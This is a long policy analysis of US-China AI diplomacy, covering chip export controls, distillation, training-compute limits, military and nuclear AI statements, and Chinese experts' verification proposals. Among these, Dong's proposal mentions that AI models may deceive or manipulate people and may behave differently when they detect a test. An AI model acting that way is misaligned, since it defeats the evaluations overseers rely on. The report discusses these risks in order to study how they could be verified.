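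China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. The Business Times described a tacit understanding under which China keeps critical minerals flowing and Washington holds off on new technology restrictions. Each side now has reason to say the other has broken it. American officials were already complaining about slow deliveries of magnets before the November rule.

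Triolo predicted in September that China would answer new controls with wider restrictions on rare earths, but it had not done so by early December. China had suspended a separate ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That suspension was due to end on 27 November, but China extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*.

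China thus passed up an easy chance to retaliate, but only for two months. The main truce expires on 10 January, and the commerce ministry has said it hopes to settle a further extension through high-level contacts before the end of the year, according to Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement to Jan 10*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral" of controls by negotiating with the friendlier members of Trump's team. On that view, Beijing is keeping its leverage for the January deadline. Beijing may also think the rule will be weakly enforced and not worth a trade war.

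### Access to American models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, so they can refuse customers or cut them off. Anthropic excluded China from early access to Mythos, which it said had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software. The research firm IDC China warned that this could leave Chinese companies a generation behind in cyber defence, according to The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that users outside China could lose access too.

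No public record shows China asking for access to Mythos or any other American model in the trade talks, perhaps because such access would be worth little to a government that wants self-reliance. A narrower and more plausible request would be for warnings about vulnerabilities that American models find in software used in both countries, so that China could fix them without using the models. Washington might agree to that more readily, though its intelligence agencies may want to keep some of those vulnerabilities secret.

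The two countries also disagree about distillation, in which a company sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company never obtains the original weights, but its model picks up some of the same abilities with much less computing power. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

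This dispute complicates a deal on chips. A distilled model can be more capable than its training compute would suggest, so a developer could keep to a limit on training compute and still gain abilities the limit was meant to prevent. Breaches of a rule against distillation would also be hard to prove, because the questions used to distill a model can look like ordinary customer requests and most of the evidence is in the American company's own records. Either Beijing would have to trust the company's account, or the company would have to show its customers' data to someone Beijing trusted.

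Triolo has criticised Anthropic for attributing Chinese progress to "illicit extraction" and loopholes, which he thinks will make technical talks on safety harder. An American company can reasonably object to distillation, but if Washington wants rules against it, Chinese negotiators will probably ask for something in return.

### Are chips a condition of safety talks?

Former Biden administration officials have said that in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation tied progress on AI safety to the removal of chip controls. This is the best evidence that China links the two issues rather than just complaining about the controls, but it is an American account of a private meeting.

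Some evidence also suggests that China wanted economic officials to run the new dialogue. Before the May summit, it proposed that Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice-minister of finance, lead the talks, according to a source briefed on the proposal and quoted in a Reuters report in The Business Times. So the decision to put AI alongside trade was probably not Washington's alone. But Beijing may have suggested Bessent simply because he was the American official it worked with best, so the proposal doesn't show that it wanted to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

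China agreed to the incident channel in September without any public concession on chips, which suggests that such a concession is not a strict condition. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who attended the AI talks in New York, said that nobody had raised export controls there and that Washington had taken controls related to national security "off the table" in the trade talks. Greer had a political interest in showing that he had given nothing away. The Chinese side may have stayed quiet because it already knew the answer, but it still accepted the channel.

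Shenzhen was a harder test of whether Beijing makes chip access a condition of talking at all. The chip rule gave Xi a good excuse to stop discussing AI, but three days later he asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. He would probably have held back if chip access were a condition. It is not known whether the rule affected the separate session planned for late November.

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University who has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, has advised discussing chips and AI governance in separate meetings. He told Reuters in May that China probably hoped the United States would "distinguish between AI governance and technological containment". Separate meetings would stop a dispute over Nvidia from ending a discussion about rogue AI agents. They would also suit Beijing by making it harder for Washington to present its chip controls as a safety measure.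 So far, however, the two governments have handled the subjects together.

On balance, China does not seem to demand chips in return for talks or incident warnings, which require it to give up little. It would have to give up much more under a limit on training, so it would be much more likely to repeat the demand it reportedly made in Geneva.

### A chip quota for a training limit

Suppose that Washington offers China 200,000 chips a year, delivered in four batches of 50,000. The chips are newer than the H200, which would be a poor offer because Beijing already buys fewer H200s than Washington would allow. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In return, China agrees to a limit that inspectors could check: no company will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a single model. The United States accepts the same limit, because Beijing would be unlikely to accept one that applied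 only to China.

Chips rarely work at full speed during training, so assume that they manage 40% of it. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one batch could perform:

50,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is less than a third of the limit. Three batches together would fall just short of it in 90 days, but all four could exceed it, reaching about 1.25 × 10²⁷. A company could also exceed it with fewer chips by training for longer or adding Chinese chips. The quota therefore helps supply the chips needed to cheat, and inspections would matter more with each delivery.

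| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Evidence about the largest Chinese training runs, and a record of where 200,000 chips should be | Chips it cannot yet make in sufficient numbers, and a limit that also binds its rival |
| Loses | Part of its lead in computing power, and the freedom to train larger models | Some secrecy about its data centres, sales for its own chipmakers, and the same freedom to train |
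| Can reverse | Future deliveries, and its own compliance with the limit | Access for inspectors, and its own compliance with the limit |
| Cannot reverse | Deliveries already made | Anything that inspectors have already learned, and time lost to the limit |

Delivering the chips in small batches would give both sides some protection. If inspectors found a problem after the first delivery, Washington could cancel the remaining 150,000 chips. If a batch failed to arrive, China could refuse further inspections. After the last delivery, however, Washington would have nothing left to withhold unless it had promised more chips for the following year.

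Washington could reduce its risk by offering rented computing power in Malaysia or Singapore instead, and the November rule already provides a licensing system for this. It could end the rentals if China broke the limit, and inspectors could work outside Chinese territory. Beijing would probably value the rentals less for the same reasons. China reportedly asked for high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but supplying it would be much riskier for Washington, which could neither take the memory back nor easily track it once Chinese companies had built it into their own processors.

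Some American experts would reject any deal that gives China chips in return for limits on its AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks the United States should tighten the controls while holding talks on AI safety, so that it can extend its lead and then press China to adopt its rules. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider relaxing the controls in return for a safety pact, since they haven't stopped China from building powerful AI. McGuire's objection is strongest if a limit on training is hard to check, because China would then get the chips and might keep training in secret. Mallaby's case gets weaker as Chinese chips improve, because China will then concede less for a quota of American ones.

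Another difficulty is that a limit on training would have to last much longer than anything the trade teams have agreed on so far. Both governments have recently agreed to short suspensions, with expiry dates in January for the truce, the 16 American entities and the minerals. Short suspensions work for tariffs, which a government can restore overnight. But a large training run can last for months, and a company could use a two-month agreement to assemble chips and data, then start training the day after it expired.

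## Military AI, nuclear weapons and the security assurances China seeks

China has endorsed very few statements on military AI. It has joined the United States in saying that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it has endorsed one of three declarations from international summits on military AI. A vote or a signature is stronger evidence of what a government wants than a request in trade talks, because it is public and going back on it has some consequences. But these texts are not binding, so China could support them without changing anything it was doing. Refusing a harmless-looking declaration is mildly embarrassing, so China's refusals probably reflect real objections, either to the text or to the forum.

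### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made the nuclear statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. It is one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), in which the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the next, they stressed in even looser terms that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

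The statement has no legal force. It doesn't define human control, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explained that nuclear command systems also watch for attacks, plan responses and carry out orders. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and a president has six minutes to accept or reject the advice. The government would still be keeping its word, because a human makes the decision.

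The statement has no provision for verification, and adding one would be hard. An inspector would have to examine the software that controls nuclear weapons. Neither government is likely to allow that, and either could change the software after the inspector left.

Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, and called the principle "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The promise therefore required very little of either side. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman still ranked the promise as the most significant advance in the two countries' official contacts on AI, though they called the results modest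 overall. The understanding on military operations that Bessent described after Shenzhen would go further, but the 2024 statement at least exists in writing.

### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, China and the United States both endorsed a modest "call to action" that carried no legal commitment, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not.

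GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) pointed out that the Seoul blueprint included a pledge to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China turned this down two months before it accepted the narrower wording in Lima. A plausible explanation is that Beijing found the pledge too broad, since "all actions" could include early warning and planning.

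That can't be the whole explanation, because China also declined to endorse the declaration from the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, which left out human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that the United States declined too. Of the 85 countries that attended, 40 had endorsed the declaration by late February. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. Attendees quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that strains between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate, but those strains hardly explain China's decision.

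Beijing may dislike the forum, which two American allies started outside the United Nations. After the Seoul summit, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China wanted an "open, just and effective" mechanism for governing military AI, according to Global Times (2024). But China had endorsed the 2023 text in the same forum, so dislike of the forum explains at most part of its decision to stay out. By 2026 China also had a simpler reason, since its main rival, the United States, had not accepted the declaration.

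### China's votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI on 1 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States voted against all of them and China against none.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
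| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 (164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining) | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in the military domain, December 2025 (167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining) | For, or did not vote | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 (118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining) | Abstained | Against |
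| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In these votes, China may have differed from the United States mostly in manner, though it looks more cooperative. The resolutions were nonbinding and certain to pass. By abstaining, China avoided an unpopular vote against them and a new commitment. It also avoided siding with the United States and Russia, which had already opposed two of the resolutions in committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

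The resolution on nuclear command, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is the most relevant to verification. It cites the Lima statement approvingly and also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to tell other governments about them voluntarily. This falls far short of inspection and includes an exception for national security, yet China still withheld its support.

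According to RSIS, China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, while Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out the benefits of AI in nuclear command. A Chinese official who shared either view could still support private talks with Washington on the subject.

China's abstention on human control in nuclear command doesn't prove that it opposes human control, because a government can withhold support from a resolution while agreeing with parts of it. On the same day, China voted against a resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, which included a call for nuclear states not to threaten countries without them. China makes that promise unconditionally and wants other nuclear states to make it too. It again voted against a Japan-led resolution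 on abolishing nuclear weapons in October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

China has stayed near the middle of the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a UN call for negotiations and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China was not among the five, but it may have abstained again.

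A conference in Geneva then agreed in November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising to make it binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so a government happy with a weak result can let others object. China's silence there could therefore reflect either support for binding rules or relief at avoiding them.

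### What China means by strategic stability

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in November 2025, sets out the government's position on nuclear weapons and military AI. It says that humans must take ultimate responsibility for the use of military AI and keep the relevant weapons under their control, and that China will not enter an AI arms race. As Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) noted, the white paper doesn't commit China to restrictions on particular weapons. It also doesn't mention the Lima statement.

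The white paper refers to "strategic stability" throughout. Western strategists usually use the phrase to mean that neither of two nuclear powers has a good reason to strike first or to build more weapons quickly. Chinese officials use it more broadly, for a balance of power in which no country can threaten the others from a position of overwhelming strength. The white paper says that "a certain country", plainly the United States, is upsetting that balance. Its complaints include the size of the American arsenal, missiles based in Asia, and Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. It also treats military uses of space, cyberspace and AI as new challenges to stability.

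This broader meaning could complicate the action plan on strategic stability that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. American officials might expect a plan for hotlines and contacts between the two militaries. Chinese officials want those too. The white paper gives priority to preventing crises, and in September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. But the Chinese side could also reasonably expect to discuss missile defence, American bases, and any AI system that makes Chinese missiles easier to find.

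### Weakness and secrecy

China has refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way talks on nuclear weapons, arguing mainly that its arsenal is much smaller. In the white paper, it asks the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first, in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner". The other nuclear powers would join "when conditions are ripe", a very vague condition. By the same reasoning, the country with more computing power would have to accept limits and inspectors on its AI first. That differs from the equal treatment Beijing asks for in its statements on AI.

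The white paper also says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security. It says that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present, and gives China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) thought that fuller disclosure about the arsenal was never likely.

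A weaker country has a military reason to keep the number and locations of its nuclear weapons secret. A nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its enemy can destroy 95% of those it can find. If the enemy knows where all of them are, about 5 survive, and a modest missile defence might stop those. If it can find only 60, about 43 survive. A country with 1,000 missiles could publish every location and still expect to have 50 left. The stronger country can therefore be open and still deter an attack, and the weaker one may see its calls for transparency as requests for a list of targets.

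The argument applies differently to AI because large data centres are hard to hide. An inspector inside a Chinese data centre might learn how many chips were Chinese, how often they failed, and whether memory or networking was holding them back. Washington could use that information to choose its next export controls. It might also tighten the controls if the inspector found that Chinese developers were doing better than expected.

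But secrecy also frightens the United States. An American planner who doesn't know how many missiles China has, or what AI it is training, will tend to assume the worst, because underestimating a rival is usually the more dangerous mistake. Washington then builds more missile defences and restricts more chips, which makes China less secure and gives it more reason for secrecy. The white paper, for example, says that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level it needs, but gives no number of warheads. It is also China's first statement on nuclear policy since the rapid growth of its arsenal became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*. Its promise of restraint is not very reassuring when outsiders can see the forces growing and don't know where the growth will stop.

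The growth of China's nuclear arsenal also weakens its case for secrecy, because China can disclose more about a larger arsenal without endangering it. The case against secrecy is even stronger for AI, because American developers would have little reason to keep to a limit on training if Beijing offered no evidence that Chinese developers were doing the same.

### Assurances against attack

A security assurance is a promise by one state not to use a capability, or information it receives, to harm another. Chinese officials have asked most clearly for promises about nuclear attack. In January 1994, China sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty that would bar all five from using nuclear weapons first against one another. It repeated the idea in a July 2024 paper for a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and said a political statement would also be acceptable.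 In 1998, China and the United States declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other.

These promises would involve little inspection, which could do little to verify them anyway. A country can retarget a missile quickly, and a promise not to strike first can't be tested until someone breaks it. Storing warheads away from missiles would offer some evidence of good faith, because preparing an attack would take longer and might be visible. But the white paper lists "rapid response" among the capabilities that China is improving, which suggests that China wants to shorten that preparation. China's long record of asking for mutual promises is good evidence that it wants to feel safer from American nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence that it would accept checks in return.

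Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted arms control talks as well as climate talks. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan, the same month it renewed its no-first-use proposal. The suspension did not prevent Xi from agreeing four months later to the Lima statement, a short promise between leaders, but it would have disrupted a verification scheme that needed regular meetings.

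Chinese officials have asked for restraint in cyberspace in more general terms. The white paper accuses "a certain country" of attacking other nations' critical infrastructure, and in Lima, Biden accused China of the same. An obvious step would be for both governments to promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure, but no public record shows China proposing this in the AI dialogue. Each government would have to rely on its own investigators to identify an attacker, and the other would probably dispute their findings.

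Chinese officials are not known to have asked for protection against a sudden American lead in AI. The closest they have come is the white paper's complaint that "a certain country" seeks "absolute strategic superiority". The fear would be reasonable, because if one country's AI could find hidden missiles or disable the other's military communications, a nuclear force that had seemed safe might become vulnerable within months. But a promise not to use such a lead would offer little protection in a crisis, and for now outsiders can only infer that Beijing wants this assurance.

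### Assurances against exclusion

China might also want Washington to promise no new technology restrictions while the two sides are talking. Outsiders have mostly described it this way. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, published before the May 2026 summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that Xi might seek a "floor" under American efforts to limit China's AI. On this view, Xi would accept continued competition but want to keep it from becoming wider containment. Triolo similarly guessed that China had sought assurances against new chip controls in September.

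Chinese officials have publicly asked for more than a freeze, and the white paper repeats their call for an end to technology barriers. China has also sponsored a UN resolution, first submitted in 2021, that calls for removing undue restrictions on technology for peaceful uses. Since China wants the barriers removed, it would presumably also welcome a freeze, and its commerce ministry came close to asking for one when it complained that the November rule broke the leaders' consensus. The scholar Sun Chenghao advises keeping AI governance separate from chips, which would serve a related purpose but is not a request for a freeze.

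Of all the promises China might want, a US promise not to add export controls would be the easiest to verify, because Washington publishes its export rules and Chinese companies would notice a new one immediately. The promise would be harder to keep. The president can tell the Commerce Department to hold off on new controls, but he can't stop Congress from passing a law, and a new administration could drop the promise. China could allow each round of inspections only if no new controls had been added, but then any trade dispute could disrupt the inspections.

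### Assurances about what inspectors learn

China is not known to have officially asked for a promise that inspectors will not misuse what they learn in a data centre. Since it has accepted no inspections of this kind, its officials have had little reason to raise the matter. But China insists that transparency be voluntary, so it would very probably want such an assurance before it let anyone in.

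The white paper says each country has a right to exercise jurisdiction over the data and computing infrastructure in its territory, and to protect them from theft and attack. Chinese authorities could cite that right to insist on examining an inspection device and approving any information that left the building. On chemical weapons, the white paper supports impartial investigations but opposes "political manipulations" and attempts to bypass the agreed procedures. Beijing might make the same objection if an American official accused a Chinese company of cheating without waiting for the agreed inspectors to report.

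An agreement could forbid inspectors from passing their findings to intelligence services or to the officials who write export controls, and require them to delete their records after a fixed time. Neither rule would reassure Beijing much if the inspectors worked for the American government, because they would still remember what they had seen, and China could hardly prove that a later export control came from their reports. China would get better protection from a device that never showed inspectors the sensitive information and an operator that did not answer to Washington.

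## What Chinese experts propose, and what joint expert meetings agreed

In August 2026 the Chinese scholar Dong Ting published an article calling for checks on AI that would keep sensitive information from the people doing the checking. Dong is an associate professor at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a foreign policy institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most other Chinese experts who write about cooperation with Washington have asked for less, such as technical meetings and a shared vocabulary. None of them speaks for the government, but Dong's article shows that a scholar at a leading state university can argue for verification in public.

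### Dong's case for verification

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that the two countries shouldn't wait until they trust each other. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong wants similar verification for AI that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

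Before a company released a model, third parties would test whether it could write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, or deceive and manipulate people. Other testers could repeat the tests. After release, the system would keep records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, in a form that would show any tampering. Others besides the developer would also hold the records. Dong says that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the model's weights or data.

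Dong gives two reasons why a single certificate isn't enough. Developers update their models quickly, so a test in March may be little help in judging the version customers use in June. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Dong also expects governments to cheat, and thinks AI verification must be at least as adversarial as arms control.

The proposal is less definite about who would do the testing. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere decide together what to test and how, which suggests they would also share in developing the tools. But the article doesn't name an operator, and "independent" could mean independent of the company or of both governments. A Chinese state laboratory might be independent of the developer DeepSeek and still take instructions from Beijing.

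It is also mostly a proposal for checking whether models are safe, not whether a government is keeping a promise. Technical experts often use "verification" in this narrower sense. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, uses it to mean assessing whether a system works as specified. Dong's records could help with both tasks because they would show which model a company was running, though not what the company was doing on undeclared chips.

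Dong has a second motive for wanting a joint design. In much of the article, Dong complains that American institutions write the safety standards for American products, and that terms such as "safety case" have become tools of industrial policy. A jointly designed system would take some of that power away from Washington. The proposal can still be sincere, but this motive suggests that Dong would reject an entirely American scheme, even a technically excellent one.

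Chinese developers would probably have to allow more access than they do now. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained the current rules in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. A framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee recommends that developers validate safety during training but doesn't require it. If "continuous" verification includes training, Dong is asking for something that China doesn't yet require at home.

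### Cooperation that needs little checking

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, made a more modest proposal three weeks later in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wants the two governments to begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals. They could list kinds of infrastructure that should be off-limits to AI-enabled cyber operations, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activity.

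For failures of advanced AI systems, she suggests a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare testing methods, incident reporting and release practices. She doesn't propose that the group check whether either side is keeping its promises. She also recommends that agencies in both countries name emergency contact points, which is close to the incident channel Trump and Xi agreed on later that month. Officials may already have been negotiating that channel when she wrote, so the agreement isn't evidence that she influenced it.

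Xiao wants scientists to be able to meet online or in third countries, because some worry that taking part in a discussion could make later travel or academic exchanges harder. A joint technical group would have the same problem, since neither government could easily send its best engineers to the other's laboratories if they feared being questioned on arrival.

She is unusually frank about her own government. She writes that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives" for the dialogue, and that this has left Washington to shape much of the discussion. Her account matches the official record. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian later published an agenda for the November round, but that agenda had no official standing.

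Xiao also thinks both governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington imposed new ones just before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still raised AI safety there, so Beijing doesn't seem to insist on such restraint, at least for talks.

Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao, who also advises keeping chips out of the safety talks, has focused on nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he wants Britain, France and Russia to join the 2024 Lima statement and the subject to move into the United Nations. He also wants China and the United States to turn the statement's principle into detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks.

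In a May 2026 CISS article, Sun rejected a complete ban on AI in nuclear command as unrealistic and said the two sides should also consider AI's possible benefits. He suggested they agree on red lines instead, which might, for example, allow AI to sort satellite images but forbid it to recommend a launch. Such red lines would be as hard to verify as the Lima statement, and Sun is not known to have proposed a way to verify them.

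Sun's proposal to use the United Nations doesn't fit China's recent conduct very well, since China abstained on the General Assembly's resolution about AI in nuclear command. China might support a different text, but its abstention is a reason not to treat Sun's plan as an early draft of Chinese policy.

### Who defines the risks

Cai Cuihong is deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. In May, according to the same newsletter, she set three conditions for cooperation. The first was reciprocity. She said the two sides should exchange incident reports and methods for testing models, but China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

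This is a more specific version of the government's demand for equal standing, and it applies to verification, though Cai doesn't appear to have used the word. She objects to who writes the rules, so a scheme would fail her condition if American officials alone wrote the tests, even if the tests were fair and applied to both countries.

Her second condition is a narrow scope. Cai would cover cyberattacks, loss of control of autonomous systems, and AI in nuclear command, but she doesn't want safety to become a reason for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her third is that a few technological powers must not run AI governance among themselves. By contrast, an essay published the day before by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, argued that only China and the United States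 have the capacity to lead other countries towards an effective framework. Cai's third condition would favour an international operator, while the CICIR essay is easier to reconcile with a bilateral one.

Three research assistants at Cai's centre applied the same concern about authorship to chips. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they wrote that the American condition that H200 chips pass through the United States for testing before going to China had increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. They added that accepting "unilateral testing requirements" could look like recognising Washington's authority over supply chains. They are junior researchers, but their reasoning applies almost unchanged to a verification device that only Americans had tested.

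They also called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. They have a point, since Chinese buyers can count the chips that arrive. Americans would want something they could count in return, but the article doesn't suggest anything.

Liu Chong directs the centre for research on technology and strategy at CICIR, an institution close to the state. His main proposal is a common language for AI risks, according to Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), a South Korean report that credits the *South China Morning Post*. He thinks AI changes too quickly for abstract red lines, and would rather have the two countries adjust their response as the risk rises.

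In Liu's examples, the two sides would agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. The last would amount to a conditional limit on training, which goes much further than Chinese officials have gone in public. He adds that neither country would need to share core technology or model parameters, which include the weights.

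A sliding scale is harder to verify than a fixed line. Suppose the two governments agreed that a developer must stop training once its model could complete 20 of 100 test break-ins. One laboratory gives its model an hour for each attempt and reports 19 successes. An outside tester gives the same model three hours and better tools, and reports 31. Both counts are correct, so the governments would have to agree on the exact test and on who runs it. Liu is not reported to have named anyone for that role.

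An advantage of his approach is that it weakens the strong reason a government has to hide that it crossed a fixed line, which would mean it had broken its word. Under a scale with several levels, the government could report that a model had moved from the second level to the third and take the agreed precautions without admitting a violation.

Another CICIR director, Li Yan, has argued for incident notification and joint exercises based on extreme scenarios. In HK01's *中美AI博弈*, a commentary on a Hong Kong news site, she also suggested that multilateral frameworks could set red lines for the rivalry itself. This is compatible with the view of Liu, who was writing about the behaviour of AI systems, but their emphasis differs enough to suggest that the ministry hasn't given its think tank a single position to argue.

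### The five proposals compared

| Expert and institution | Calls for verification? | Who would do it | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Tsinghua (CISS) | Yes | Unnamed third parties, using jointly designed methods | Model weights, data and trade secrets |
| Xiao, Tsinghua (CISS) | No, only shared testing methods and incident reports | Nobody, though a joint group would compare methods | Not specified |
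| Cai, Fudan | Not directly | Nobody named, but not under rules set only by Washington | Not specified |
| Sun, Tsinghua (CISS) | No known call | Nobody named | Not specified |
| Liu, CICIR | No reported call | Nobody named | Core technology and model parameters |

Both experts who specify what must stay secret include model weights. Keeping weights secret would protect American companies at least as much as Chinese ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private while several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Chinese companies would probably worry more about revealing their training methods, their unreleased models and the state of their chips. Dong's term "trade secrets" might cover all of these, but an agreement would have to list them.

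None of the five experts rules out a foreign role in verification or says that an American could enter a Chinese data centre. The three from CISS and CICIR who discuss testing or incidents in most detail all propose that the two sides first agree on definitions and methods. This may be sensible preparation, but it could also let either government postpone inspections for years.

### What the scientists' meetings agreed

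The best-known joint call for verification comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises them. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), four professors convened the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024: Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Yao and Geoffrey Hinton signed the Venice statement. Yao, Bengio and Hinton have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

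IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks governments to prepare for AI emergencies, require developers to provide safety assurances that independent auditors would check, and support independent research on verification. The research would develop techniques to let states "rigorously verify" safety claims by developers "and potentially other states", according to IT-Online. The scientists wanted it done around the world and funded by many governments and philanthropists.

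The Venice signatories thus saw states as the verifiers and focused mostly on who would develop the tools. Wide funding would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss a tool as American, or for Washington to dismiss it as Chinese, but it wouldn't settle who should test the finished tool for hidden functions or who should run it. The scientists also wrote about "safety-related claims". A government could let others check one such claim, that a model refuses to help make a weapon, while still hiding how much computing power it had used for training.

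The statement binds nobody, although a public database of AI policy documents lists it as "enacted". The scientists, including Yao and Hinton, had no authority over any company or ministry, so they can't open Chinese or American data centres to inspectors.

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports Zhang as saying that governments, including China's, used IDAIS statements as references for their policies and regulations. He may well know, but he helped convene the meetings and gave no example of a Chinese rule that drew on them. Even if he is right, officials could have used the warnings about extreme risks and ignored the passage on checking other states.

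Yao and Hinton also took part in the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the meeting dealt mainly with misalignment, and participants again urged international cooperation. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. IDAIS is not known to have held a meeting in 2026.

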